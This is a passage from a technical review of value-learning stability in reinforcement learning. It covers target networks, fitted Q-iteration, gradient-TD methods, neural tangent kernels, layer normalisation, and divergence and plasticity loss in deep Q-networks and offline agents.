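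If α is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of C, (I − αC)ᵐ tends to zero as m grows, and the last method approaches fitted Q-iteration. Stability can improve as m increases, as people often expect, but it can also get worse, because A and F may have very different eigenvalues.

**TD learning converges, fitted Q-iteration diverges.** Change the value of state 2 from 2w to −2w, and again update only state 1. At γ = 0.9 a TD update multiplies w by 1 − 2.8α, which is 0.72 at α = 0.1. Fitted Q-iteration moves w all the way to its target and multiplies it by −1.8. With a target network, the factor for each block of m updates is

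−1.8 + 2.8(1 − α)ᵐ.

At α = 0.1 this converges for m up to 11 and diverges from 12 onwards, with the target alternating in sign and growing in magnitude. Reducing α to 0.01 raises the limit to 124. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if TD learning converges for small enough steps, so does a target network with any fixed m, but the range of safe step sizes may shrink to nothing as m grows.

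**Fitted Q-iteration can converge where TD learning diverges.** We can see this by adding a second parameter to the earlier two-state chain, with γ = 0.99 and state 1 receiving 90% of the updates. The features are now (1, 0.5) for state 1 and (2, 0) for state 2. The two parameters can represent any values for the two states, so fitted Q-iteration reproduces the full Bellman update and converges at a rate of 0.99. But the eigenvalues of A, about −0.006 ± 0.016i, have negative real parts, so TD learning diverges at every step size.

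In this second example, a target network restores convergence. At α = 0.1, the learner still diverges if the target is fixed for 7 updates, but converges if it is fixed for 8 or more. The most effective period is about 40 updates, which reduces the error 100-fold in about 7,000 updates. With longer periods, the learner spends more time fitting each target but makes less progress towards the solution.

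### When does a target network help?

Under the same assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove that fitted Q-iteration converges if and only if, for every step size in the allowed range, all sufficiently long target periods converge. A target network with a long period can therefore repair TD learning when the spectral radius of F is below 1, but not when it is above 1. The original example with values w and 2w falls into the latter group. Its factor for each block is

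1 + (2γ − 1)[1 − (1 − α)ᵐ],

which is above 1 for every m when γ > 1/2. The target network slows the divergence without stopping it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise notes that target networks change the path of the estimates but not the solution they approach, and that they do not rescue cases of this kind.

Wu and colleagues also warn that a longer period can cause divergence when the features are linearly dependent, because part of the preconditioner M then grows in proportion to m. This does not seem right for the average update. Every update changes w by a combination of the updated states' feature vectors. The growing part of M acts only on directions perpendicular to all those vectors, so it has no effect on the update.

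*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) extends the analysis to updates that choose the best action. Each policy now has its own version of F and of the TD matrix, and joint spectral radii replace the spectral radii. If the joint spectral radius for the fitted versions is below 1, Q-learning with any sufficiently long target period converges to the exact solution of the projected equation. If the joint spectral radius for plain Q-learning is below 1, it converges with a period of one update. An intermediate period can fail the test of having a joint spectral radius below 1 when both extremes pass it, or pass when both fail. As with value iteration, failing the test does not prove divergence.

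Many algorithms change the target a little at every update instead of replacing it periodically. Lee proves that this also converges if the target moves slowly enough and the joint spectral radius for the fitted versions is below 1. The target does have to move, because otherwise its error never changes.

For a table with equal updates, Lee gives the worst-case factor for a block of m updates as

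γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᵐ.

This factor decreases per block as m grows, but not per update. At γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and m = 10, one block multiplies the error in the common level by 0.935, while ten ordinary updates multiply it by 0.904. A 100-fold reduction takes about 690 updates with the target network and 459 without it. When ordinary updates are already stable, fixing the target only delays the spread of new information.

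Other results get convergence by changing the algorithm further. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* combines target networks with projections and regularisation, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero. In the example with values w and 2w at γ = 0.9, a pull of more than 0.8w per unit step would stop w from growing. However, Lee notes that the algorithm then converges to a regularised solution rather than the solution of the projected equation.

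*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) also covers nonlinear approximation. It shows that a well-chosen target period can guarantee convergence under regularity conditions, even with off-policy data. Wu and colleagues point out that these conditions already make the fully fitted method converge, so the result does not contradict the failures above.

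### More parameters than states

If the feature vectors of all the states are linearly independent, as in Baird's counterexample, the parameters can represent any set of values exactly. Fitted Q-iteration then fits its targets without error, so it reproduces the ordinary Bellman update, which converges for any sampling distribution. Learning with a target network also converges if the time between target updates is long enough and the step size is suitable. This is the simplest case in which over-parameterisation, having more parameters than the data require, makes off-policy learning stable.

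Extra parameters do not stabilise TD learning on their own, as Baird's example shows. Multiplying the parameter update by Φ gives the error in the values:

e ← [I − αΦΦᵀD(I − γP)]e.

The entry of ΦΦᵀ for two states is the inner product of their feature vectors, φ(s)ᵀφ(s'), and it measures how strongly an update at one state changes the estimate at the other. If the feature vectors are perpendicular, ΦΦᵀ is diagonal and the update is the same as in a table with a different step size for each state. Wu and colleagues prove that TD learning is stable in this case. Linearly independent vectors can still have large inner products. In the two-parameter example above, the inner product of the two states' vectors is 2, while that of state 1's vector with itself is 1.25, so updating state 1 changes the estimate for state 2 more than the estimate for state 1.

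Convergence also depends on which states the parameters can fit. In the example with values w and 2w, the data contain updates for only one state, and one parameter can fit that state's target perfectly. Fitted Q-iteration still diverges because the target depends on the value of state 2, and the data contain no updates to correct it. Lee reviews a 2024 result by Che and colleagues that combines target networks with over-parameterisation to stabilise off-policy learning. The result needs further assumptions, which according to Wu and colleagues concern the features, the transitions and the sampling distribution.

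### Following a true gradient

TD learning resembles gradient descent on the squared TD error, but it ignores the effect of w on the target. Gradient-TD methods take this effect into account by descending a fixed objective, the projected Bellman error

(b − Aw)ᵀC⁻¹(b − Aw).

With the usual factor of 2 absorbed into the step size, the average update multiplies the parameter error by

I − αAᵀC⁻¹A.

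If A is invertible, AᵀC⁻¹A is symmetric with all positive eigenvalues, so the updates converge for any small enough step size, whatever the sampling distribution. In the example with values w and 2w at γ = 0.9, A is −0.8 and C is 1. Each update therefore multiplies the error by 1 − 0.64α, instead of 1 + 0.8α as in TD learning. At α = 0.1, the error shrinks 100-fold in 70 updates.

But A now appears twice, which makes slow modes slower. For a tabular random walk on a ring, with a simulator that updates every state together, D and C can both be replaced by I. The all-ones mode then has an eigenvalue of 1 − γ under TD learning and (1 − γ)² under the gradient method. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, TD learning takes 459 updates to reduce the error shared by all states 100-fold, and the gradient method takes 4,603. On-policy TD learning is already stable, so the gradient method provides no additional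 guarantee there.

An agent that learns from samples also has to estimate C⁻¹(b − Aw). Rawat describes how Sutton and colleagues did this in 2009 by rewriting the objective as a saddle-point problem, in which one set of parameters minimises a function while another maximises it. The second set estimates C⁻¹(b − Aw) and is learned alongside w. Their methods (GTD, GTD2 and TDC) converge off-policy with linear features, but the updates to w don't point in the right direction until this estimate is reasonably accurate.

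*Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) tests related methods on control tasks with neural networks. Q-learning with a plain gradient correction learned very slowly. Regularising the correction made learning stable and insensitive to the step size. Ordinary Q-learning also performed well, and target networks updated every 4, 64 or 256 steps made it worse on these tasks. That fits the linear analysis, in which a target network helps only if it removes an instability.

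## What does the linear analysis explain about deep reinforcement learning?

A small change in a neural network's parameters changes its output almost linearly, even though the output is not a linear function of the parameters. One small update of a deep TD learner is therefore nearly the same as an update with fixed features, and eigenvalues determine which errors the update shrinks. Over many updates the features change, so the linear analysis becomes an approximation that needs testing on real networks.

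### How an update at one state moves the others

Let θ be the list of a network's parameters and V(s) its estimate for state s. The gradient ∇V(s) lists how fast V(s) changes with each parameter. If δ(s) is the TD error at state s, TD learning makes the change

θ ← θ + αδ(s)∇V(s).

For small α, this step changes the estimate at any state x by the inner product of the step with ∇V(x):

change in V(x) ≈ αK(x, s)δ(s), where K(x, s) = ∇V(x)ᵀ∇V(s).

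The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for x and s measures how strongly an update at s moves the estimate at x. The vector of average TD errors is (γP − I)V + r, so if all states receive equal updates, the estimates follow

V ← V + αK((γP − I)V + r),

and their error follows

e ← [I − αK(I − γP)]e.

For a table, K = I, and for linear features, K = ΦΦᵀ, as in the previous section. If some states receive more updates than others, KD replaces K, where D is the diagonal matrix of visit frequencies. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derived this rule for action values in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*. They point out that it separates the three parts of the deadly triad, with function approximation entering through K, off-policy data through D, and bootstrapping through the target.

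In a network, K depends on θ and changes during training. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the rule above is a true linear dynamical system. Practical networks have finite width, and an agent's data also change as its behaviour improves. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that kernel analysis normally relies on assumptions that don't match how people train these agents. It proposes its own formulation and reports that learning with it is stable and converges.

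### What the kernel does to the modes

In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, the small-step flow in a table shrinks the common level of the two states' errors at a rate of 0.1 and the difference between them at a rate of 0.37. Suppose a network's kernel K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so an update at either state moves the other's value almost as far. This kernel multiplies equal changes in both states by 1.9 and opposite changes by 0.1, so the rates become 0.19 for the common level and 0.037 for the difference. The network therefore learns the common level about five times as fast as the difference, whereas a table learns the difference faster.

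A kernel can also make learning unstable. Suppose that the agent updates only state x, which always leads to state y. The TD error is r + γV(y) − V(x), and one small update multiplies it by

1 + α[γK(y, x) − K(x, x)].

If γK(y, x) is greater than K(x, x), each update moves the target further than it moves the estimate, and the TD error grows. This happens in the earlier example with values w and 2w, where K(x, x) = 1 and K(y, x) = 2.

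In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) simulated a larger case in which fifty states form a circle, the agent always moves to the next state, and a single state gives a reward. Only 40 states receive updates, so the targets also depend on estimates that change only through generalisation. The kernel decreases with distance, over a length scale of 0.01, 1 or 100 states. At γ = 0.99, TD learning diverged with the widest kernel, but Monte Carlo learning did not. The two narrower kernels were stable but predicted roughly zero for the ten states without updates. Under Monte Carlo learning, the widest kernel generalised better but blurred the jump in value at the reward.

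### Do learned features line up with the slow modes?

Under the small-step flow, value errors line up with P's slow eigenvectors, as an earlier section described. Lyle and Rowland also asked how this affects the features an agent learns. They split a network into features Φ and a final layer of weights w, with V = Φw, and let several final layers, or heads, make predictions from the same features.

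When all rewards are zero and the heads are w₁, …, w_M, the features change at the rate

−(I − γP)Φ(w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w_Mw_Mᵀ).

If the heads are random, fixed and suitably scaled, the sum in brackets approaches the identity matrix as M grows. Each column of Φ then follows the same flow as a table of values, so k features come to span the k slowest modes, which are again those with the largest λ, not the largest |λ|.

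Deep agents normally train the heads too, which can change the result. Lyle and Rowland simulated ten features on a four-room grid of 105 squares with no rewards. With 20 or 200 fixed heads, the features converged to smooth eigenvectors, as the theory predicts. When the heads were also trained, a feature at first resembled a smooth eigenvector but later converged to the one with the most negative eigenvalue, which is the fastest mode under the flow. With a single head, the features did not meaningfully converge to any eigenvector.

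The theory also applies to auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that an agent learns in order to improve its features. With zero rewards, the flow shrinks the features towards zero, so an agent that rarely sees a reward risks losing them. If each head instead predicts the value of its own random reward function, the features settle at (I − γP)⁻¹Z, where Z is a random matrix, and do not vanish. Lyle and Rowland therefore expected random rewards to help most in games with sparse rewards.

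Lyle and Rowland tested this by adding auxiliary tasks to a variant of the deep Q-network on five Atari games, plus a version of Pong that hid the points the agent conceded. Random rewards generally did well in the two games with sparse rewards, especially in Montezuma's Revenge. Lyle and Rowland had expected worse performance in the games with frequent rewards, but performance improved there too, although learning in Seaquest was unstable. Random rewards are therefore useful, but preventing the features from vanishing may not be the main reason.

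### When features and heads learn together

Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, let the features and the heads learn together. They measure the error by

E = ½eᵀD(I − γP)e,

where D contains the policy's own long-run visit frequencies. E is positive unless the error is zero. In a reversible chain, D(I − γP) is symmetric, so the gradient of E with respect to the error is D(I − γP)e. This is exactly the negative of the average TD error weighted by D. The flow of TD learning therefore descends E, and E never rises, even though Φ and w are both changing.

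The algebra uses only the gradient of V, so it works for any differentiable network, however much its kernel changes. The spiral in the previous section could diverge only because its chain was not reversible. Tang and Munos simulated 100 random problems that were very unlikely to be reversible, and the median E still tended to fall, though not at every moment.

A low error doesn't mean that the features describe the transitions well. A single feature equal to the value function predicts perfectly but contains little information about P. For their result about features, Tang and Munos assume that P is symmetric, that the heads always have their best values for the current features, and that the agent predicts values for enough random reward functions. The features then steadily increase

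tr(Φᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹Φ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of the inverse are 1/(1 − γλ), so for features of fixed lengths and angles the maximum is at the modes with the largest λ. The lengths and angles do stay fixed under this flow, which prevents the features from collapsing. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that they reach the maximum, because learning can also stop at other sets of eigenvectors.

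This differs from Lyle and Rowland's simulation with trained heads, in which features went to the fastest mode. The rewards in that simulation were zero, so the heads had nothing to predict. When the rewards are random, a head magnifies them most along the slow modes.

In simulations with 30 states and two features, eight random rewards brought the trace above 0.8 of the maximum possible for a symmetric P. But on 15 Atari games, predicting random rewards improved only marginally on a deep Q-network with a tuned learning rate. Tang and Munos tried training the heads faster than the features, to match their theorem more closely, and performance usually got worse. They suggest that the fast heads left too little error for the features to learn from.

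He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Eigensubspace of Temporal-Difference Dynamics and How It Improves Value Approximation*, built an algorithm on the all-ones mode. They first confirmed on FrozenLake, a small grid game, that the error under a fixed policy approaches this mode before the error disappears. Their algorithm penalises differences among the TD errors in a batch, which pushes the errors towards a common value. Adding this penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, improved performance by an average of 16.6% on 26 simulated control tasks. The algorithm was the best of those they compared on 20 of the tasks. The penalty also reduces the variance of the estimates, which could improve performance whatever the eigenvectors of P are, so the scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

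### Which parts of the values come first?

Lyle and colleagues connect a mode's rate under the small-step flow, 1 − γλ for real λ, to smoothness. They call a value function smooth if each state's value is close to the average value at the next step, and they measure total variation by summing |V(s) − (PV)(s)| over states. For an eigenvector, this sum is |1 − λ| times the sum of its absolute entries, so an eigenvector with λ near 1 is smooth, while one with λ near −1 tends to flip sign at every step. Because the rate 1 − γλ increases as λ decreases, TD learning in a table fits the least smooth parts first.

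Smoothness here depends on how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, not on how similar the states look. Two frames on either side of a doorway in a video game can look completely different but be one step apart, so their values are probably similar.

The TD error gives another view of the same order. If the eigenvectors of P are perpendicular and have length 1, and aᵢ is the size of the error along eigenvector i, the squared length of the vector of TD errors is

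(1 − γλ₁)²a₁² + … + (1 − γλₙ)²aₙ².

At γ = 0.99, a value error along an eigenvector with λ = −1 contributes about 40,000 times as much to the sum of squared Bellman errors as an equally large error that shifts every state's value by the same amount.

Lyle and colleagues state that this sum is an upper bound for any P with real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, but the bound can fail when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, if the error is the eigenvector (1, 1) minus the eigenvector (1, −2), each scaled to length 1, the sum is 0.147 but the true squared length is 0.170, because the two parts reinforce each other. The bound holds for symmetric transition matrices. The order in which the modes decay doesn't depend on the bound.

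To illustrate the order, Lyle and colleagues divided the MountainCar task into a grid of states. An underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, so the value jumps between states from which the car can reach the top directly and states from which it must swing back first. They ran TD learning with a table and a step size of 0.1, and the errors shrank more slowly along 25 of the smoothest eigenvectors than along 25 with negative eigenvalues. This confirms the formula on a realistic value function, but it is weak evidence about networks, because a table does not generalise between states.

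A network's kernel can reverse the order in which errors shrink. In the earlier random walk on a ring of 51 states, with γ = 0.99 and equal updates, suppose an update to one state's value changes the value of a state d steps away by exp(−d²/8) times as much. Waves around the ring are eigenvectors of both this kernel and P, so the rates multiply. The next table scales the kernel so that the common level shrinks at the same rate as in tabular learning.

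| Error | Rate with separate values | Rate with the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Common level | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| One wave around the ring | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Five waves | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| 25 waves | 0.999 | below 0.00000001 |

With the kernel, the five-wave error disappears fastest and the most jagged error hardly changes. Bootstrapping speeds up learning of the jagged parts relative to the smooth ones, and the kernel has the opposite effect, so we can't predict the order in which a network learns them without knowing both. Lyle and colleagues describe this as a tension and argue that it harms generalisation because the smooth parts, which the kernel could extend to new states, appear late in the targets.

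### What early targets do to a network

Lyle and colleagues then considered networks whose kernel changes during training. They suggested that a network that has to fit rapidly varying targets early in training will learn to treat states separately and keep doing so later. In a small test, they trained networks first on rapidly varying functions and then on a value function. These networks interpolated badly between the training states.

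To measure the effect in full agents, they took one training step for each transition in a sample and recorded how much the step changed the prediction at every sampled state. They arranged these changes in a matrix and counted the singular values above a tenth of the largest one. They call this count the update rank. A lookup table has a high update rank because each step changes only one entry, while a network that moves all its predictions together has an update rank of 1.

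The first of two hypotheses was that TD learning would weaken generalisation compared with a freshly initialised network. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of deep Q-networks was low at first and rose considerably within five million frames. The rank stayed low when agents saw no rewards and their targets therefore had no rapidly varying part. Both results agree with the hypothesis. But an agent without rewards also has very little to learn, which could by itself keep its network near its initial state.

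The second hypothesis was that TD learning would weaken generalisation more than policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ten levels of each of the 16 games in ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated. One algorithm had separate networks for the policy and the values. Early in training, its value network, which received only TD updates, had a higher update rank than the policy networks in every game, though the policy networks overtook it later in some. The measurements therefore support the hypothesis for early training, when the theory predicts the strongest effect.

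If early targets cause lasting damage, a new network trained only on the final result should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the finished policies from ProcGen and tested them on unseen levels. Scores improved clearly in five games, and the gap between training and test performance was no worse in the others. But the new networks also had fixed targets, and Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to both this and the absence of TD updates. Fixed targets would probably make imitation helpful even if the order of the modes did not matter.

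The mathematics behind the lasting effect is also less direct than the mathematics of the flow. When steps have a finite size, one part of the correction to the flow penalises large gradients, but another favours updates that move neighbouring states in the same direction, which seems to help generalisation. Lyle and colleagues argue that the jagged early targets override this second effect. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the eigenvalues of P.

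### Can the kernel predict how a network will behave?

Achiam and colleagues give two conditions that together make a Q-learning update with a constant kernel a contraction in the maximum norm. First, the step size must be small enough. Second, for each state-action pair, the data-weighted sum of the other pairs' effects on it must be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times its effect on itself, or about 0.5% at γ = 0.99. No ordinary network comes close to meeting the second condition, yet many learn successfully, so failing it does not predict divergence. Achiam and colleagues call it "extremely restrictive" and use it only as a guide to which networks should behave better.

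They measured the kernels of networks before training, on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robot tasks. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units and used one of three activation functions. The influence of pairs on each other, relative to a pair's influence on itself, increased with depth but had no clear relation to width. This relative influence was usually highest with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. With sine units, pairs had little influence on each other and a strong influence on themselves.

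This suggested that in a network with sine units, each update should move the estimates more directly toward their targets. Achiam and colleagues then trained both types with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and measured the alignment between the intended change and the actual one. The sine networks had better alignment, as the kernel at the start of training had indicated. That prediction was only about the direction of updates, though, and the sine networks generally earned lower rewards, perhaps partly because the other settings had been tuned for ReLU networks.

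Achiam and colleagues also designed an algorithm that multiplies the TD errors in each batch by the inverse of the batch's kernel. To first order, this cancels K and restores the tabular update for the pairs in the batch. The algorithm used no target network. With sine units, it was stable on five simulated robot tasks and performed roughly as well as TD3 and SAC, ahead on some tasks and behind on others. With ReLU units, it still diverged occasionally. Inverting a batch's kernel cannot correct the update's effect on pairs outside the batch, which the targets also depend on. Lower learning rates stopped the divergence but reduced performance somewhat.

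### The self-excitation eigenvalue

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, tested a sharper prediction. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try actions for itself. Let X be the recorded state-action pairs, and let X* be the next states paired with the actions that currently look best there. If the kernel and the best-looking actions stop changing, small steps multiply the vector of TD errors by I + αA, where

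A = γK(X*, X) − K(X, X).

Learning diverges if any eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. For a single transition, this is the condition from the start of this section. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the self-excitation eigenvalue, because when its real part is positive, raising the estimates raises their targets even more.

Both assumptions need evidence, since the proof for a constant kernel requires infinite width. On tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets, Yue and colleagues found that three-layer networks reached a stage where the kernel changed in size but hardly in direction. The actions with the highest estimated values also settled, usually at the edge of the allowed range. They do not know why networks reach this stage.

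They trained with a range of discount factors and found that higher ones gave larger eigenvalues. The runs with a positive eigenvalue were exactly those in which the estimates eventually exceeded one million. During training, the eigenvalue rose at the same time as the estimates began to inflate. A positive eigenvalue therefore reliably indicates an unstable run, but on this evidence it may not appear much before the estimates start to inflate.

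The growth was faster than a linear system can produce. With fixed features, an unstable mode grows exponentially. In a two-layer ReLU network, however, the output and the kernel both grow roughly with the square of the parameters. The relative growth rate is then proportional to the error u, so du/dt = cu² for some constant c. Under this equation, 1/u falls linearly to zero, so u reaches infinity in a finite time.

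Yue and colleagues used this to forecast when a diverging run would collapse. They fitted a straight line to 1/u between steps 450 and 500, and the line, when extended, reached zero at step 605. They then continued the run, and the network's estimates and parameters became undefined at that step. They were forecasting only about a hundred steps ahead. For the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step, their theory implies that the estimates of a three-layer network should grow as the cube of time, and the experiments matched this.

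The analysis leaves out slowly updated target networks, which most practical algorithms use, and methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The close match between theory and experiment therefore applies to a simplified algorithm that is more prone to diverge than the usual ones.

### Why layer normalisation helps

Layer normalisation rescales the signals within a layer so that they have a standard mean and spread for every input. People were already using it successfully in reinforcement learning before Yue and colleagues explained why it works.

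Yue and colleagues base their explanation on the shape of the kernel. Far from the data, a ReLU network is nearly linear, so a small change near the data can cause a large change far away. They computed the kernel of a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and two inputs. An update at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as it changed the output at the updated point. This effect gives extreme actions high value estimates by accident, and once the targets use those actions, γK(X*, X) can exceed K(X, X). With layer normalisation, the update's effect was greatest at the updated point and decreased with distance.

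On a simulated walking task, layer normalisation kept both the self-excitation eigenvalue and the estimates low. Weight normalisation, which rescales the parameters, lowered the eigenvalue by less. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways to prevent overfitting, did little, and learning diverged much as it did without them. Batch normalisation started with a low eigenvalue that rose during training, and its estimates swung widely. The eigenvalue therefore distinguished the methods that prevented divergence from those that did not. This is better evidence for the explanation than layer normalisation's success alone.

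Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the transitions from nine robot data sets, which made every algorithm they tried diverge. Adding layer normalisation raised the total score of one of them, conservative Q-learning, from 50 to 300, but it made only a marginal difference with the complete data. That pattern fits the kernel account, because an agent with few transitions must rely more often on estimates that its data never correct directly.

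Yue and colleagues also tried layer normalisation in online learning, where the agent collects new data during training. On two robot tasks, SAC without a slowly changing target network scored almost nothing, but with layer normalisation it did as well as standard SAC, which uses one. They did not extend the eigenvalue test to online learning, and their theory does not cover it because new transitions keep changing the direction of the kernel.

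## What does the linear analysis leave unexplained in deep reinforcement learning?

The linear error rule assumes that the policy, the data distribution and the kernel stay fixed, and that every update equals its expected value. Deep agents violate all four assumptions. These violations sometimes make learning more stable than the analysis suggests, but they also cause failures that no eigenvalue of a fixed P describes.

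### How often do deep agents diverge?

With linear features, the deadly triad can make estimates grow without limit. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested how often this happens to deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games. They varied the network size, the number of steps before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), how the next action is selected and evaluated when computing the target, and how strongly the agent favours surprising transitions during replay. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times per game for about 20 million frames.

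The experiments limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. Any larger estimate counted as soft divergence. Soft divergence was common, and estimates often passed a million. But they typically fell back below 100, and no run produced an undefined number, as unbounded growth eventually would.

| Change | Soft divergence, Q-learning | Soft divergence, double Q-learning |
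|---|---|---|
| From 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% to 21% of runs | also fell |
| From small to larger networks | 53% to 67% | about 10% throughout |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

The effect of longer returns fits the linear analysis, because longer returns shrink the error more with each update. The effect of network size surprised van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables. Larger networks also earned the highest scores, although soft divergence was generally associated with poor play. Some Q-learning agents played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, probably because most of the error was the same for all actions and didn't change their ranking.

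Those agents made one update for every four steps of experience. Newer agents often make several updates per step to learn from less data, and the value estimates of some do explode. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained soft actor-critic with four updates per step. Its critic, the network that estimates values, had 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation. On a simulated walking task, the critic's estimates exploded in 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds. In a separate test with networks of standard size, the estimates stayed bounded even at 16 updates per step. Adding layer normalisation to the large critic prevented every explosion in 32 paired runs but lowered the median score.

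Bu and colleagues stopped each run when its loss passed a threshold, which usually happened when the estimates were in the hundreds of thousands. The Atari estimates had recovered from higher values, so the experiment cannot show that growing estimates never recover.

### How a changing kernel allows recovery

Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of the estimates by extending the earlier example, in which state 1 always leads to state 2 and the values are w and 2w. If the agent updates both states equally often at γ = 0.9, each pair of updates multiplies w by about 1 + 0.4α, so w diverges. They added a parameter u, which made the values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and let the agent learn both parameters.

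For small steps at γ = 0.9, each pair of updates now multiplies w by

1 + α(0.4 + 0.3u − 0.2u²)

and adds αw²(0.6 − 0.2u) to u. As w grows, u rises faster, and once u passes 2.35 the factor drops below 1. Starting from w = 0.01 and u = 0, the estimate for state 2 climbs from 0.02 to about 10 and then returns to zero, while u settles near 2.9. The rise in u brings the two values closer together, from a ratio of 2 to about 1.26, so an increase at state 1 no longer raises its target so much. With u fixed at zero, the features and the kernel would not change, and w would grow forever.

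### Policies and data that keep changing

Value iteration eventually stops switching policies if there is only one optimal policy, but deep Q-networks switch constantly. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical Atari run, a single gradient update changes the greedy action in about 10% of all states. Yue and colleagues, however, saw the greedy actions settle in their offline robot tasks, so whether a fixed P is a reasonable approximation depends on the setting.

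Many of these switches are probably between actions with nearly equal values, which would change P much more than the values. They still affect how the agent behaves. Reducing the churn can lower performance, and agents with enough churn can explore without deliberately random actions. The linear analysis misses this benefit because it treats errors in the estimates only as something to remove.

Under prioritised replay, the data distribution changes too, because the agent replays transitions with large TD errors more often. The matrix of update frequencies, D, therefore depends on the errors that the updates are meant to reduce. Stronger prioritisation led to more soft divergence, as the table shows. Reweighting the updates to correct for the unequal sampling partly offset this effect.

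### Noise that doesn't average out

Under a linear update, noise with mean zero leaves the expected error unchanged. Taking a maximum removes this protection. Suppose that four actions are equally good and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is then about 0.103 too high on average. If this happens in every state, bootstrapping accumulates the bias until it reaches

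γ × 0.103/(1 − γ),

or 10.2 at γ = 0.99. This calculation does not involve P at all. A bias that is equal everywhere would not affect decisions, but in practice some actions have noisier estimates than others, and the agent tends to prefer those that it overestimates most.

Double Q-learning reduces overestimation bias by picking the next action with one network and scoring it with another, so an overestimate by the first is less likely to inflate the score. The usual version scores with the target network, which also makes the targets change more slowly. To separate these effects, van Hasselt and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the target network picked the action and the current network scored it. Soft divergence fell from 61% of runs with plain Q-learning to 33%, so reducing overestimation prevented nearly half of the soft divergences even though the network was still learning from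 its own latest estimates. The versions that scored with the target network were even more stable.

Sampling noise cannot be the only problem in deep RL, because larger batches bring each update closer to its expected value but do not always help. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin et al., 2025) found that larger batches lowered the TD error on the training data at every network size. On held-out transitions, however, they often raised the error for networks with 256 or 512 units per layer, while wider networks could use larger batches without harm.

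Fu and colleagues traced the problem to the targets. They trained a second, passive critic to fit the main network's targets but never used it to produce targets. Even a wide passive critic had a high held-out error on targets from a narrow network, while a narrow one could fit targets from a wide network quite well. In a small network, a more accurate step on one batch apparently does more damage to the targets for other transitions.

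### Plasticity and exploration

A linear learner with fixed features can fit a new target as easily late in training as at the start. A neural network may lose this ability, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) identified an early version of the problem and called it capacity loss. In a supervised test with a sequence of targets, capacity loss was greatest in small networks with ReLU units.

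A common sign of lost plasticity is a large share of dormant units, which hardly respond to any input. Dormant units contribute little to the gradients from which the kernel is computed, so the kernel would reflect their presence. The eigenvalues of P would not, because the environment and the policy can stay the same while the network loses plasticity.

Plasticity loss and divergence are also different failures. Bu and colleagues trained agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with 16 updates per step. More than three quarters of the critic's units became dormant, yet scores kept rising and its value estimates stayed in the hundreds. On the walking task, the share of dormant units early in training predicted explosions no better than chance. Dormancy still hurt performance, since periodically resetting the HalfCheetah critic raised scores for all six seeds in a paired comparison.

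Exploration can fail even when the value estimates have converged. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, van Hasselt and colleagues' best setting scored 0.0% on a scale where 100% is human performance. If an agent has never seen a reward, estimates of zero satisfy the Bellman equation for everything it has experienced. A faster or more stable update would not help this agent, because it needs different data.

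### Do long horizons fail because of slow contraction?

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data alone lets offline agents solve harder tasks. They collected up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, including rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. None of the four standard algorithms they tried mastered all the tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. The same algorithms generally improved with more data on easier versions, such as one with two cubes.

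Making the networks 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but was not enough. Lower learning rates, slower target networks and larger ensembles made little difference. Replacing one-step targets with 25-step or 50-step targets helped substantially on many tasks, with networks of the same size.

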